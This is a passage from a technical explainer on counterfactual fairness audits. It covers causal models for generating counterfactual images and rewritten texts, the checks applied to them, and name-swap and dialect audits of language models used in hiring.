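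Claims about improved classifiers also depend on the choice of graph. Su and colleagues report that their method reduced unfairness by race on the COMPAS records from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 68.3 to 65.2 per cent. They measured unfairness against a graph drawn at random from the equivalence class that PC had learned, so the improvement is real only if that graph is close to the true one. A predictor limited to definite non-descendants scored 0.188, although it should have scored zero if the reference graph belonged to the class that the predictor relied on.

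To cover the main disagreement about COMPAS, an auditor would have to include graphs in which race and the criminal record share a hidden cause, as well as graphs in which race affects the record. The range of switch rates for Valério and colleagues' three classifiers would then extend down to zero. It could also extend above their estimates, since a hidden cause may mask part of an effect or exaggerate it.

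## Image classifiers

Court records are divided into columns that can serve as variables in a causal graph, so auditors who disagree about COMPAS can identify the arrow they dispute. The pixels in a photograph have no fixed meaning. A colour picture of a face, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, consists of 12,288 numbers, and drawing an arrow from sex to each of them would be useless because the same pixel can show a cheek in one photograph and the background in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every number, even though the person hasn't changed.

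The graph therefore has to name latent attributes, which the picture shows but the file doesn't list, such as sex characteristics, age, hair length and lighting. Arrows connect these attributes to one another, as in any causal graph, and further arrows run from them to a single node for the whole image, X. The equation for that node is a generator:

X = g(attributes, U_X).

The background variable U_X covers everything the graph doesn't name, such as the shape of a person's ears or the wallpaper behind them.

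*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attributes separate from the generator. In its example of a brain scan, sex, age and a gene variant affect brain volume, while brain volume and age affect the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. To find out how a dementia classifier would have classified a patient if the patient's sex had been different, an auditor first calculates a new brain volume and ventricle size, using the same arithmetic as for Bob's income. The generator then produces a scan with these values.

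A program can edit a scan directly without following a causal model. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) points out that medical imaging researchers often call any edit that preserves the patient's identity a counterfactual. The paper calls these edits "image counterfactuals" and uses "causal counterfactual" for changes that follow a causal model. An audit of counterfactual fairness needs causal counterfactuals.

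### A deep structural causal model, step by step

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, gave a general method for building such models with neural networks as the equations. They used normalising flows, which are reversible, for attributes that are single numbers, such as age, and a variational autoencoder for the image. The encoder compresses the image into a short code, z, and the decoder turns the code and the attributes back into an image. The decoded image lacks fine detail, so a second background variable, u, records how much each pixel of the original differs from it.

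1. **Fitting.** The modeller labels the attributes in the training images, draws the arrows, and trains a network for each variable that has causes in the graph.
2. **Abduction.** For the person in question, the flows run backwards to give the background variable of each attribute. The encoder gives z, and comparing the decoder's image with the real one gives u.
3. **Action.** The modeller sets the protected attribute to a' and recomputes the attributes downstream of it.
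4. **Prediction.** The decoder draws an image from the same z and the new attributes, and the model adds back the detail in u.

In the version that Pawlowski and colleagues tested, the last three steps reduce to

x' = x + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes),

where μ is the decoder's image. Suppose a pixel on someone's cheek has a brightness of 140, and the decoder gives 120 with the old attributes and 90 with the new ones. The counterfactual pixel is then 140 + 90 − 120 = 110. A generator that simply drew a face with the new attributes would give 90 and lose the 20 units that belong to this particular cheek, perhaps because of a scar.

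The method was tested on handwritten digits whose thickness and brightness followed equations the researchers had written, so the correct counterfactuals were known. Thicker strokes made a digit brighter. A typical digit with a thickness of 2.5 has a brightness of about 160, and the same digit with a thickness of 4.5 would have a brightness of about 252. The table compares three models on making each digit 2 units thicker.

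| Model | What happens to the digit | Average error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | Nothing | 41.6 |
| Arrows from thickness and brightness to the image | Thicker, but no brighter | 31.8 |
| The same, plus an arrow from thickness to brightness | Thicker and brighter | 17.6 |

The second model reconstructed the original digits slightly better than the third, with an average error of 4.26 compared with 4.43. An auditor who judged the models by this error would therefore have chosen the second, which had the missing arrow.

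Pawlowski and colleagues also fitted a model to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had no true counterfactuals for these scans, but suggest that scanning the same person again a few years later could approximate a counterfactual for age. A repeat scan cannot do this for sex at birth or race.

The method assumes there are no hidden common causes and needs a label for every attribute. Later models can fill in missing labels. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), for example, uses a model that predicts them from the image. If a predicted label is wrong, the counterfactual starts from the wrong attributes and will probably be wrong too.

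### From autoencoders to diffusion models

Simple autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) uses a hierarchical autoencoder, which has a series of codes instead of one. More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps.

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, run this process in reverse, from a photograph and its actual attributes back to the noise pattern that would have produced the photograph. They then run it forwards from the same noise with the counterfactual attributes. The noise pattern acts as the background variable U_X, and an additional code preserves features such as facial structure.

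Rasal and colleagues' model of celebrity photographs includes an arrow from smiling to an open mouth. In early experiments, changing the smile sometimes also removed people's glasses or hair. The researchers attributed this to spurious correlations and gave the generator four more attributes (sex, lipstick, baldness and hats), which they kept fixed. If the model omits an attribute, the generator may treat its effect as that of a correlated attribute, much as with region at Nadia's college.

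Many people now edit photographs with a ready-made diffusion model and a written instruction. Vishnubhatla and colleagues warn that recovering a noise pattern from such a model isn't abduction, because nobody trained the diffusion model as an equation in a causal model. The pattern can reproduce the photograph without being the person's background variable. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions under which image counterfactuals are identifiable, but the modeller has to impose them during training. They include a many-dimensional version of the monotone equations discussed earlier.

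Some researchers also automate drawing the graph. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a model that processes both pictures and text draws a causal graph for a photograph, chooses what to change and works out the consequences. A diffusion model then makes the edit. The edits followed the graph more closely than those of two other methods, but the same system drew the graph, so an auditor can't use this result to judge whether the arrows are right.

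### Checking a generated counterfactual

Nobody can compare a generated face with the face the person would really have had, but an auditor can check whether the generator behaves consistently:

- **Null edit.** If the auditor asks for the attributes the person already has, the image should come back unchanged.
- **Target change.** If the auditor asks for a different sex, a separate classifier or a human judge should see a different sex.
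- **Reversed edit.** Changing the attribute and then changing it back should restore the original image.
- **Non-descendants.** Attributes that the graph says the protected attribute doesn't affect should stay the same.

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues derive the first three checks from rules that hold in every causal model. The third check applies to images only if the generator is invertible, because otherwise several counterfactuals may fit the same photograph.

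A generator can pass some of these checks and still be useless. One that always returns the original image passes the null-edit and reversed-edit checks perfectly but never changes the target. One that ignores the original and generates a new image passes only the check on the target. In tests on coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues found that repeated null edits moved an ordinary autoencoder's output away from the original. The average distance from the original was 5.98 after one null edit and 17.36 after ten, close to the 19.04 of a version that was not given the original.

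*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) reports a trade-off between two checks on photographs of faces. When all 42 of the model's codes were inferred from the photograph, null edits stayed close to the original, at a distance of 3.66, but edits to the smile were less successful, scoring 0.848 out of 1. When only 8 codes were inferred, the smile score rose to 0.933 and the distance to 20.89. The paper concludes that its three scores can show which of two models is better only if one model wins on all of them.

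The null edit is uninformative for some methods. Vishnubhatla and colleagues propose an editor that skips the noise pattern. At each step, it computes the directions in which the model would move the image under the old and new attributes, then applies the difference. In a null edit the two directions are identical, so the image can't change. Passing this check therefore doesn't show that the editor preserves a person's identity when it changes their sex.

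Checking whether an edit changed the target attribute requires a classifier, which may itself be biased. Monteiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise digits in data where colour and digit were correlated. It was 90.67 per cent accurate, compared with 99.18 per cent for one trained without the correlation. Resampling the training data to break the correlation raised accuracy to 96.70 per cent. A classifier trained to recognise sex in celebrity photographs could similarly rely on lipstick, and an edit that changed little else would then pass the check.

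For a fairness audit, the check on non-descendants is especially important. Diffusion models often respond too weakly to the requested attributes, so researchers strengthen the request with a technique called guidance. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that standard guidance strengthens every attribute in the request, including those that should stay the same. They edited the patient's sex in chest X-rays, in a model where sex, race and disease don't affect one another, and measured how much easier it became for a classifier to detect attributes that should not have changed. The classifier's score rose by 10.7 points with standard guidance and by 0.6 points when they applied strong guidance only to sex.

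Such an error could lead an audit to miss an effect of sex or to find a false one. An edit meant to change the sex shown in a sick patient's X-ray might also make the disease look more severe. If the classifier diagnosed the disease in the original, it may keep that diagnosis even though changing sex alone would have reversed it. If it missed the disease in the original, it may detect it after the edit, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the switch to sex.

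Passing all four checks doesn't show that the counterfactual is right. The mirrored equation for Nadia's score also passes them, though it gives her 68 instead of 72. A null edit leaves her score at 62, and changing her group and then reversing the change returns it to 62. The fourth check also takes its list of non-descendants from the graph, so it can't detect a missing arrow.

### 1,352 edited faces

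The switch rates given earlier for blond hair and smiling come from a study by Jung and colleagues, first published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They took test images from two public collections of faces, CelebA for blond hair and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) for smiling.

Jung and colleagues edited the photographs with InstructPix2Pix, a ready-made diffusion model that follows written instructions, by telling it to turn the woman into a man or the man into a woman. This gave 720 pairs of original and edited images from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and target label. Five annotators marked every pair as correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three marked correct. This left 230 CelebA pairs (32 per cent) and 144 LFW pairs (23 per cent).

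The filtering is a form of selection. In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57 per cent of the edits of women and 80 per cent of the edits of men, so about two thirds of the surviving originals show women. The switch rates come from faces that this editor handles well and may not apply to the people whose edits failed.

Five other annotators checked the surviving pairs. They judged that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.52 per cent of the CelebA pairs and 98.61 per cent of the LFW pairs. They also judged that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 95.98 and 93.75 per cent of cases respectively. The annotators saw the original labels as a guide, which may have made them more likely to agree that nothing else had changed.

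An error rate of 4 per cent is small compared with the ordinary CelebA network's switch rate of 10.26 per cent, but not compared with the lowest rates in the study. If an edit mistakenly turns blond hair brown, an accurate network's prediction will change, and the change will count as unfairness in the audit.

### Fewer switches, but the same gap between groups

Jung and colleagues tried several ways of training a fairer network. The simplest adds edited copies of the training photographs to the data. Another, paired training, penalises the network when its outputs for an original and its edited copy differ. They adapted this penalty from one that Russell and colleagues used for competing causal models.

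They also measured a group criterion called equalized odds, which requires that men and women with the same true label get each prediction at the same rate. The gap is the largest difference between the two sexes' rates. It would be 47 points, for example, if the network recognised 90 per cent of blond women as blond but only 43 per cent of blond men.

| Training method | Switch rate, CelebA | Equalized-odds gap, CelebA | Switch rate, LFW | Equalized-odds gap, LFW |
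|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Edited copies added | 4.65% | 44.71 | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| Paired | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 | 7.94% | 1.88 |

On CelebA, paired training cut the switch rate by three quarters, but the gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01. These are averages over four training runs from different random starting points. The gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across runs of the ordinary network, so the rise of 3.91 could be chance. The results are stronger evidence that paired training didn't close the gap than that it widened it.

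A network can give consistent answers that are wrong. The paired network classified 75.21 per cent of the edited CelebA faces correctly, compared with 77.22 per cent for the ordinary network and 90.08 per cent for the distilled network, described below.

The low switch rate may also be partly due to the choice of editor. InstructPix2Pix produced both the test pairs and the unfiltered training pairs. A network trained on such pairs learns to ignore whatever the editor tends to change, which may include traces of the editing itself. A test with another editor would show how much of the improvement remains.

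### A correlated attribute that sex doesn't cause

Earlier studies of tabular data had found that counterfactually fair classifiers also satisfied group fairness criteria. Jung and colleagues say the result differs for images because of an attribute G, such as hair length, that correlates with the protected attribute but isn't caused by it.

They divide the image into parts. X_A shows the sex characteristics, X_G shows the hair length, and X_Y shows whatever determines the true label, such as hair colour. A counterfactually fair network can't use X_A, but it can still use X_G, which stays the same in the counterfactual. Their theorem limits the resulting gap:

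|P(Ŷ = y' | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y' | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y' | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y' | X_Y, X_G')|.

The sum is over the possible values of X_Y, and the maximum is over all pairs of hair lengths, X_G and X_G'. The proof assumes that, among people with the same true label, X_Y has the same distribution for both sexes and doesn't depend on hair length. Any gap must then come from differences in hair length between the sexes. It can't be larger than the average, over X_Y, of the largest change in the prediction that hair length alone can cause.

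Suppose a network recognises 90 per cent of blond people with long hair and 50 per cent of those with short hair, and does not use sex characteristics. If 80 per cent of blond women and 20 per cent of blond men have long hair, it recognises 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men. The gap is 24 points, and the theorem's limit is 40. The gap exists even though changing a person's sex while keeping their hair the same never changes the network's answer.

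The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a network that relies on G may still have a small gap. Jung and colleagues tested whether reliance on hair length was the problem. They took 160 original CelebA photographs, painted over the hair by hand to lengthen or shorten it, and used another diffusion model to make the result look realistic. The ordinary network changed its answer for 15.27 per cent of the edited photographs and the paired network for 20.37 per cent. They suggest that a network trained to ignore one easy clue relies more on the others.

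They found the same pattern in photographs of objects and animals to which they had added two kinds of distortion, one representing sex and the other hair length. This evidence is cleaner because they controlled the correlation between the distortions and knew that neither caused the other. As the correlation grew, the paired network's switch rate stayed low but its group gap widened.

The proposed remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts from an ordinary network, which relies on hair length less than the paired one does. For each pair of images, the method averages this network's outputs for the original and the edited copy, then trains a new network to produce that average for both. The new network changed its answer for 10.85 per cent of the hair edits, and its CelebA gap was 13.23 points, but accuracy on the original CelebA test set fell from 95.53 to 93.08 per cent.

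### The graph in the annotators' instructions

Jung and colleagues used the causal graph in the instructions for judging which edits were correct, but did not give it to InstructPix2Pix. They asked a language model for 20 visual features associated with sex and, with advice from fairness experts, selected nine: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. Annotators judged whether features on this list had changed appropriately and whether the rest of the face still matched the original.

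These instructions amount to arrows from sex to the nine features and to no others. Jung and colleagues don't consider makeup a sex characteristic, but many women in the photographs wear it, and the editor tended to remove it when turning them into men. To avoid losing too many pairs, they added makeup to the list of features that could change. As a result, if a network predicts "blond" more often when it detects lipstick, the test counts this as an effect of sex.

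Hair length isn't on the list, and the theorem's example explicitly includes it as something sex doesn't cause. But hair length and makeup both depend largely on social convention. If A means sex from birth, as in the law school model, a different sex would probably have changed both. If A means only the bodily features visible in the photograph, neither should change. Under the instructions, makeup may change but hair length should stay the same, which fits neither meaning. The second group of annotators didn't check hair length, so some accepted edits may have altered it.

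The graph must also specify whether sex affects the label the network predicts. Some people dye their hair blond, and if women do so more often, some of the blond women in CelebA would have had brown hair if they had been men. Jung and colleagues rule this out by assuming that sex has no effect on the true label. If the graph included that effect, the correct counterfactual for some blond women would have brown hair, and a perfectly accurate network would fail the test by changing its prediction.

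They also show edits of age and skin colour. By Sen and Wasow's argument, a switch rate based on skin-colour edits would measure the classifier's response to skin colour, not to race as a whole.

### One face under two graphs

Suppose Ida has blond hair 35 centimetres long. Two networks answer "blond" if their score is at least 0.5. For hair of Ida's colour, the scores are

- ordinary network: 0.30 + 0.005L + 0.175F
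- paired network: 0.30 + 0.01L

where L is hair length in centimetres and F is 1 for a face with female sex characteristics and 0 for one with male ones. Both networks give Ida a score of 0.65.

In the graph that Jung and colleagues use, sex doesn't affect hair length, so Ida's counterfactual photograph shows a man's jaw and brow with the same 35 centimetres of hair.

If the graph also has an arrow from sex to hair length, the equation might be L = 10 + 20S + U, where L is hair length in centimetres, S is 1 for women and 0 for men, and U is the person's difference from the predicted length. The model predicts 30 centimetres for a woman. Ida's hair is 35 centimetres long, so her U is 5. As a man, she would have had hair 10 + 5 = 15 centimetres long.

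| Network | Original photograph | Sex changed, hair length kept | Sex changed, hair length recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Paired | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The ordinary network no longer classifies Ida as blond under either graph. The paired network passes the invariance test under the first graph but fails it under the second. If sex accounts for only part of the 20-centimetre difference between women and men, the paired network's classification changes when that part is more than 15 centimetres.

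The second graph also removes the apparent conflict between the two fairness measures. Hair length is a descendant of sex in this graph, so the theorem no longer applies, and a network that relies on hair length both fails the individual test and shows a gap between groups. The paired network's switch rate of 2.53 per cent would then probably be too low, because lengthening or shortening people's hair changed its answer in 20.37 per cent of cases, and many of these people would have had a different hair length if their sex had been different from birth.

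An auditor could permit the effect of sex through hair length, as an employer might permit its effect through experience, but there seems to be little reason to do so for a detector of blond hair. An auditor who can't decide between the graphs can make two versions of each face, one with the original hair and one with the hair length recomputed, and report a switch rate for each.

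## Text classifiers and language models

A protected attribute can be mentioned in a text or can influence how the text came to be written. A website comment may mention a group regardless of who wrote it, while a résumé describes a person whose race or sex may have affected much of its content. These cases need different causal graphs, and an edit that gives the right counterfactual for a comment can give the wrong one for a résumé.

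### Text that mentions a group

For a comment, A is the group that the text refers to. If A affects only a word or two, the auditor can produce x' by replacing them. This method is called token substitution, a token being a word or part of a word that a network processes as one unit. Garg, Perot and colleagues applied it to classifiers that detect toxic comments in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018). An ordinary network gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance. Token substitution changes the text rather than anyone's identity, so it avoids the dispute over whether race can change on its own.

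Some substitutions should change the classifier's output. People use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight". In such cases the group mentioned affects the true label as well as the text, and a classifier that gives both sentences the same label is wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer such pairs among comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, so they concentrated on those comments.

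On short non-toxic comments, the ordinary network's score changed by an average of 0.140 when one identity term replaced another. Training with a penalty on such changes reduced the average to 0.002, but for identity terms that weren't used in training, the average fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The network trained with the penalty also missed some real insults. Among comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 that the ordinary network had got right, and 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

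Substitution also goes wrong when other words depend on the group. The counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which requires two changes.

### The graph for a résumé

In a résumé, A is the applicant's own race or sex, and several arrows lead from it towards the text:

- A → name
- A → schools and qualifications
- A → career gaps, for example after having children
- A → wording, such as how confidently the applicant describes a project
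- A → dialect

All five affect the text, which affects the classifier's score. Swapping the name changes only the first, so it tests a direct effect of perceived identity.

Suppose a language model gives Elena's résumé a score of 68, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 70. According to the auditor's causal model, a man's name would have lowered her score by 1 point. But as a man she would also have had a shorter career gap and described her work more assertively, and each of these would have raised her score by 2 points.

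| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | Rejected |
| Name | 67 | Rejected |
| Name and career gap | 69 | Rejected |
| Name, career gap and wording | 71 | Interviewed |

The decision does not change in the name test, and the result even suggests that the model slightly favours women. In the full test, Elena would have got an interview if she had been a man. An auditor could permit the effect of the career gap, which gives a score of 69 and leaves the decision unchanged, but the auditor has to state that choice. A name test permits every path except the one through the name, without anyone having decided that those paths should be permitted.

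Removing the name doesn't close the other paths. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models correctly inferred an applicant's ethnic or cultural group from de-identified résumés 75.7 per cent of the time. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 per cent, depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that word choice still revealed gender in German résumés after the researchers had removed names and gendered language, while ethnicity was much harder to recover. But language models wrote those résumés, so the result shows how models write about men and women, and real applicants may write differently.

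### What else a name signals

A name test also assumes that the two names differ only in the race or sex they signal. Many audits take their names from a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or White names. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) sorts names from that experiment by the education of the mothers who had children with those names, relative to other mothers of the same race. For one racial group, 11 of 18 names fell in the highest quarter and none in the lowest, while for the other, none of 14 fell in the highest quarter and 2 fell in the lowest. Swapping names between these lists changes the applicant's apparent class as well as their apparent race.

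How much this matters depends on the classifier. The four models in *AgentFairBench* (2026) all identified the intended race of every name. One rated 93 per cent of the Black-coded names as lower in status, while another, Qwen, rated none of them lower. The same pair of names may therefore test race alone in one model and race and class together in another. A model's status rating of a name is only suggestive evidence, though, because *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes such associations from effects on decisions.

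An auditor can match names by the mother's education. This is reasonable if the counterfactual changes only the applicant's race, because a child's race doesn't affect the mother's education. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites evidence that people associate names less strongly with a race when the names are common among highly educated mothers. A matched pair may therefore show a small effect because the names barely signal race.

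### Audits that change the name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models screen applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

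These gaps are averages, in which switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the switch rates are higher. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2 per cent. The two figures imply that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of these switches may be reactions to a particular name rather than to race, and testing pairs of names from the same race would show how many.

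In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and made 40,726 requests. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

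Their study also found that a language model may recognise the test, a problem that rarely arises with tables of numbers. When the four candidates had identical applications and names associated with different races, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. But they also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models treat race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave the candidates applications of varying quality and rotated the names among them. The ties disappeared, and being listed first then affected the ranking about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

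If another model summarises the résumé before it reaches the classifier, the name may also affect the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, compared nearly a million such summaries under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied with the name, mostly in extreme cases. To include this path in the test, an auditor has to swap the name in the original résumé.

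### Audits that change something else

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested names and dialect separately on 19 models. The first experiment put different names into 211 short biographies. The second used 15 self-introductions, each written in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English with the same content. All 19 models labelled people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled writers hireable less often when the text was in African American Vernacular English, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that training may have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice but not the bias against dialect.

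Many applicants would write in standard English whatever their race, so the dialect figure isn't the effect of race on an applicant's chances. Suppose one in ten would have used the dialect if they had been Black, and the effects of dialect and name add up. The average effect through dialect would be about −3 points, which would cancel the effect of the name and leave an overall gap close to zero. But one applicant in ten would still be about 27 points less likely to get a favourable answer.

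Other audits edit the résumé's content. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) leaves out names and varies languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, so that a Tamil woman's résumé might mention classical Indian dance and cooking at a temple. These edits show how a model responds to typical signs of a group, but not what a particular applicant would have done if she had belonged to another group.

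In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) let several features vary together by generating 60,884 résumés in which names, state of residence, education and experience follow American population statistics. They estimated how much of the average effect of sex or race on a model's score passed through qualifications and how much through name and address. Both paths had significant effects in 53 of the 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and attribute.

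They also report a direct effect, one through neither path, in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé didn't openly reveal the attribute. They attribute this to the models inferring the attribute from features such as names and education, but an effect through the name belongs to the name path. If every word of the résumé stays the same, the applicant's sex cannot affect the score, so the true direct effect is zero. The estimates probably differ from zero because the analysis sorted features with many values into broad groups, and the effects of differences within those groups were counted as a direct effect.

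| Audit | Arrows from A that the edits activate | What the edits leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Schools, career gaps, wording, dialect |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Schools, career gaps, wording, dialect |
| Törnberg, first experiment | Name | The rest of the biography |
| Törnberg, second experiment | Dialect | Name and content |
| Yu and colleagues | Name, address, education, experience | Personal wording, dialect |

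### Rewriting the whole text

A full counterfactual requires changing everything that the attribute A affects, and a language model can do this in seconds. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) takes this approach with tabular records. A language model receives a person's record and a new value of A, and changes whatever other features it predicts A affects. The researchers deliberately supply no causal rules, so the graph and the equations are implicit in the language model and aren't written down for a critic to dispute. The paper checks the results against a graph that the LiNGAM algorithm learned from the data, but notes that this graph isn't necessarily the true one.

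Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote the equations out. In their invented model of job applicants, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and equals

E = 0.4 × (sex + race + age) + ε,

rounded to a whole number within that range. Sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, race and age also have number codes, and ε is a background variable. Take a woman whose codes for race and age add up to 3 and whose ε is 0.2. Her total is 1.4, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. As a man she would have had 1.8, which rounds to a master's, and this could in turn have changed her work experience and certificates.

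GPT-4o then wrote a personal statement from each set of values, using the same outline and biographical details for both. The researchers turned off random sampling of words because it would have been a background variable that changed between the two versions, and the second statement might have told a different story.

Toker and colleagues know each ε because they generated it. An auditor with a real résumé would see only the bachelor's degree and could infer only that ε was between −0.7 and 0.3. If this applicant were a man, the degree could be either a bachelor's or a master's, so at least two rewrites are defensible.

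They also tested whether another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could produce these counterfactuals by editing the original statement. The table shows how far the resulting changes in three classifiers' outputs were from the true changes, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Instruction to the rewriting model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Make the change, with no further guidance | 0.59 |
| Keep all other attributes fixed | 0.54 |
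| Keep the causes of the changed attribute fixed | 0.55 |
| Keep its causes fixed and let its effects change | 0.57 |

Toker and colleagues describe the last instruction, which matches counterfactual fairness, as the best, but their own results are slightly better when everything else is kept fixed. Those results cover changes to education and experience as well as to race and sex. One possible reason for the difference is that guessing the effects wrongly did more damage than leaving them out. A newer model would write better prose but would still have to guess the coefficients.

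Some errors are easy to catch. As with photographs, the auditor can request a null edit, which rewrites the text without changing the protected attribute. If the score changes, the rewriting caused it, perhaps by making the text read more smoothly. The auditor can also list the employers, dates and degrees in both versions and look for changes that the graph doesn't allow. Finally, the auditor can compare a rewrite that keeps all other attributes fixed with one that lets the protected attribute's effects change. If only the second rewrite changes the decision, the audit's result depends on the language model's predictions of those effects.

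Checks designed for comments can mislead when applied to résumés. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), which studied toxicity, accepts a rewrite if it is fluent, doesn't refer to the sensitive attribute, keeps the original label and has a similar meaning. A correct rewrite of a résumé may change the applicant's degree and so fail the last two conditions. Human readers can't determine which rewrite is correct either. They rated Toker and colleagues' pairs of job applications 4.07 out of 5 for plausibility as the same person in a parallel world, but versions with a bachelor's and a master's degree may be equally plausible.

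### Whether the text causes the label

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a classifier f counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) for all values a and a' of an attribute A. When A is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness. Such a classifier can depend only on W, the part of the text that A doesn't affect. The paper also shows that, for an auditor who has no counterfactual texts and checks group statistics instead, the right statistic depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

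Suppose the label is a recruiter's decision after reading the résumé, so the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to A:

W → label ← hidden cause → A

The label is a collider, so W is independent of A. A fair classifier must therefore satisfy demographic parity, meaning it gives both groups favourable answers at the same rate.

Now suppose the label is the applicant's skill, which affects what the résumé contains:

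W ← skill ← hidden cause → A

W is now associated with A, but not among people with the same skill. A fair classifier must satisfy equalized odds instead. For example, it might approve 90 per cent of skilled applicants and 20 per cent of unskilled ones in both groups. If 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other are skilled, the classifier approves 69 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second. An auditor who expected equal approval rates would wrongly call it unfair. This reasoning holds only if A doesn't affect skill, but race from birth might affect it through schooling.

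How texts are selected for the dataset can also change which condition is right. If the label and A are associated only because both affect this selection, equalized odds can be the right condition even when the text causes the label. This requires W to contain everything in the text that matters for the label once A is known.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews whose star rating, the label, had influenced the text. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial attribute, then trained classifiers with a penalty for group differences. A penalty that compared reviews with the same label reduced the switch rate to 1.4 per cent. A penalty on overall differences reduced it to 2.8 per cent at best, and also reduced accuracy. In another test where the label influenced the text, penalising overall differences made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

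Even the right statistic can't show that a classifier is counterfactually fair, because group rates can match while individual decisions depend on A. It can reliably rule out counterfactual fairness only if W and A have no common cause, as the theory assumes. Hair length broke this assumption in the photographs, and region could break it in résumés if it affects both an applicant's race and the schools they list. A counterfactually fair classifier that uses those schools might then satisfy neither demographic parity nor equalized odds.

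## Running the invariance test and reading the result

The test works the same way whether the classifier processes court records, photographs or résumés. The auditor runs the classifier on each person's actual input x and counterfactual input x', then compares the outputs. An auditor can easily make the mistake of choosing the causal graph after seeing which one gives the better result, or of treating every difference between the outputs as an effect of the protected attribute, A.

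### The procedure

1. Before running the classifier, write down what a change of A means, the graph, the equations, any permitted paths, the subgroups to examine and the largest change that will count as a pass.
2. Draw a random sample from the people whose cases the classifier will decide.
3. Compute x' for each person, or several versions if the model gives a distribution. Also make a null edit, x₀, by running the person through the same generator without changing A.
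4. Run the classifier on x, x₀ and x' with the settings it has in real use. Include any earlier steps, such as a language model that summarises each application.
5. Count the decisions that switch in each direction, record how far each score moves, and repeat this for each subgroup and each rival graph.

An overall switch rate can hide large differences between subgroups. If 1 per cent of decisions switch among 900 applicants and 21 per cent among the other 100, the overall rate is only 3 per cent.

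### Scores near a threshold

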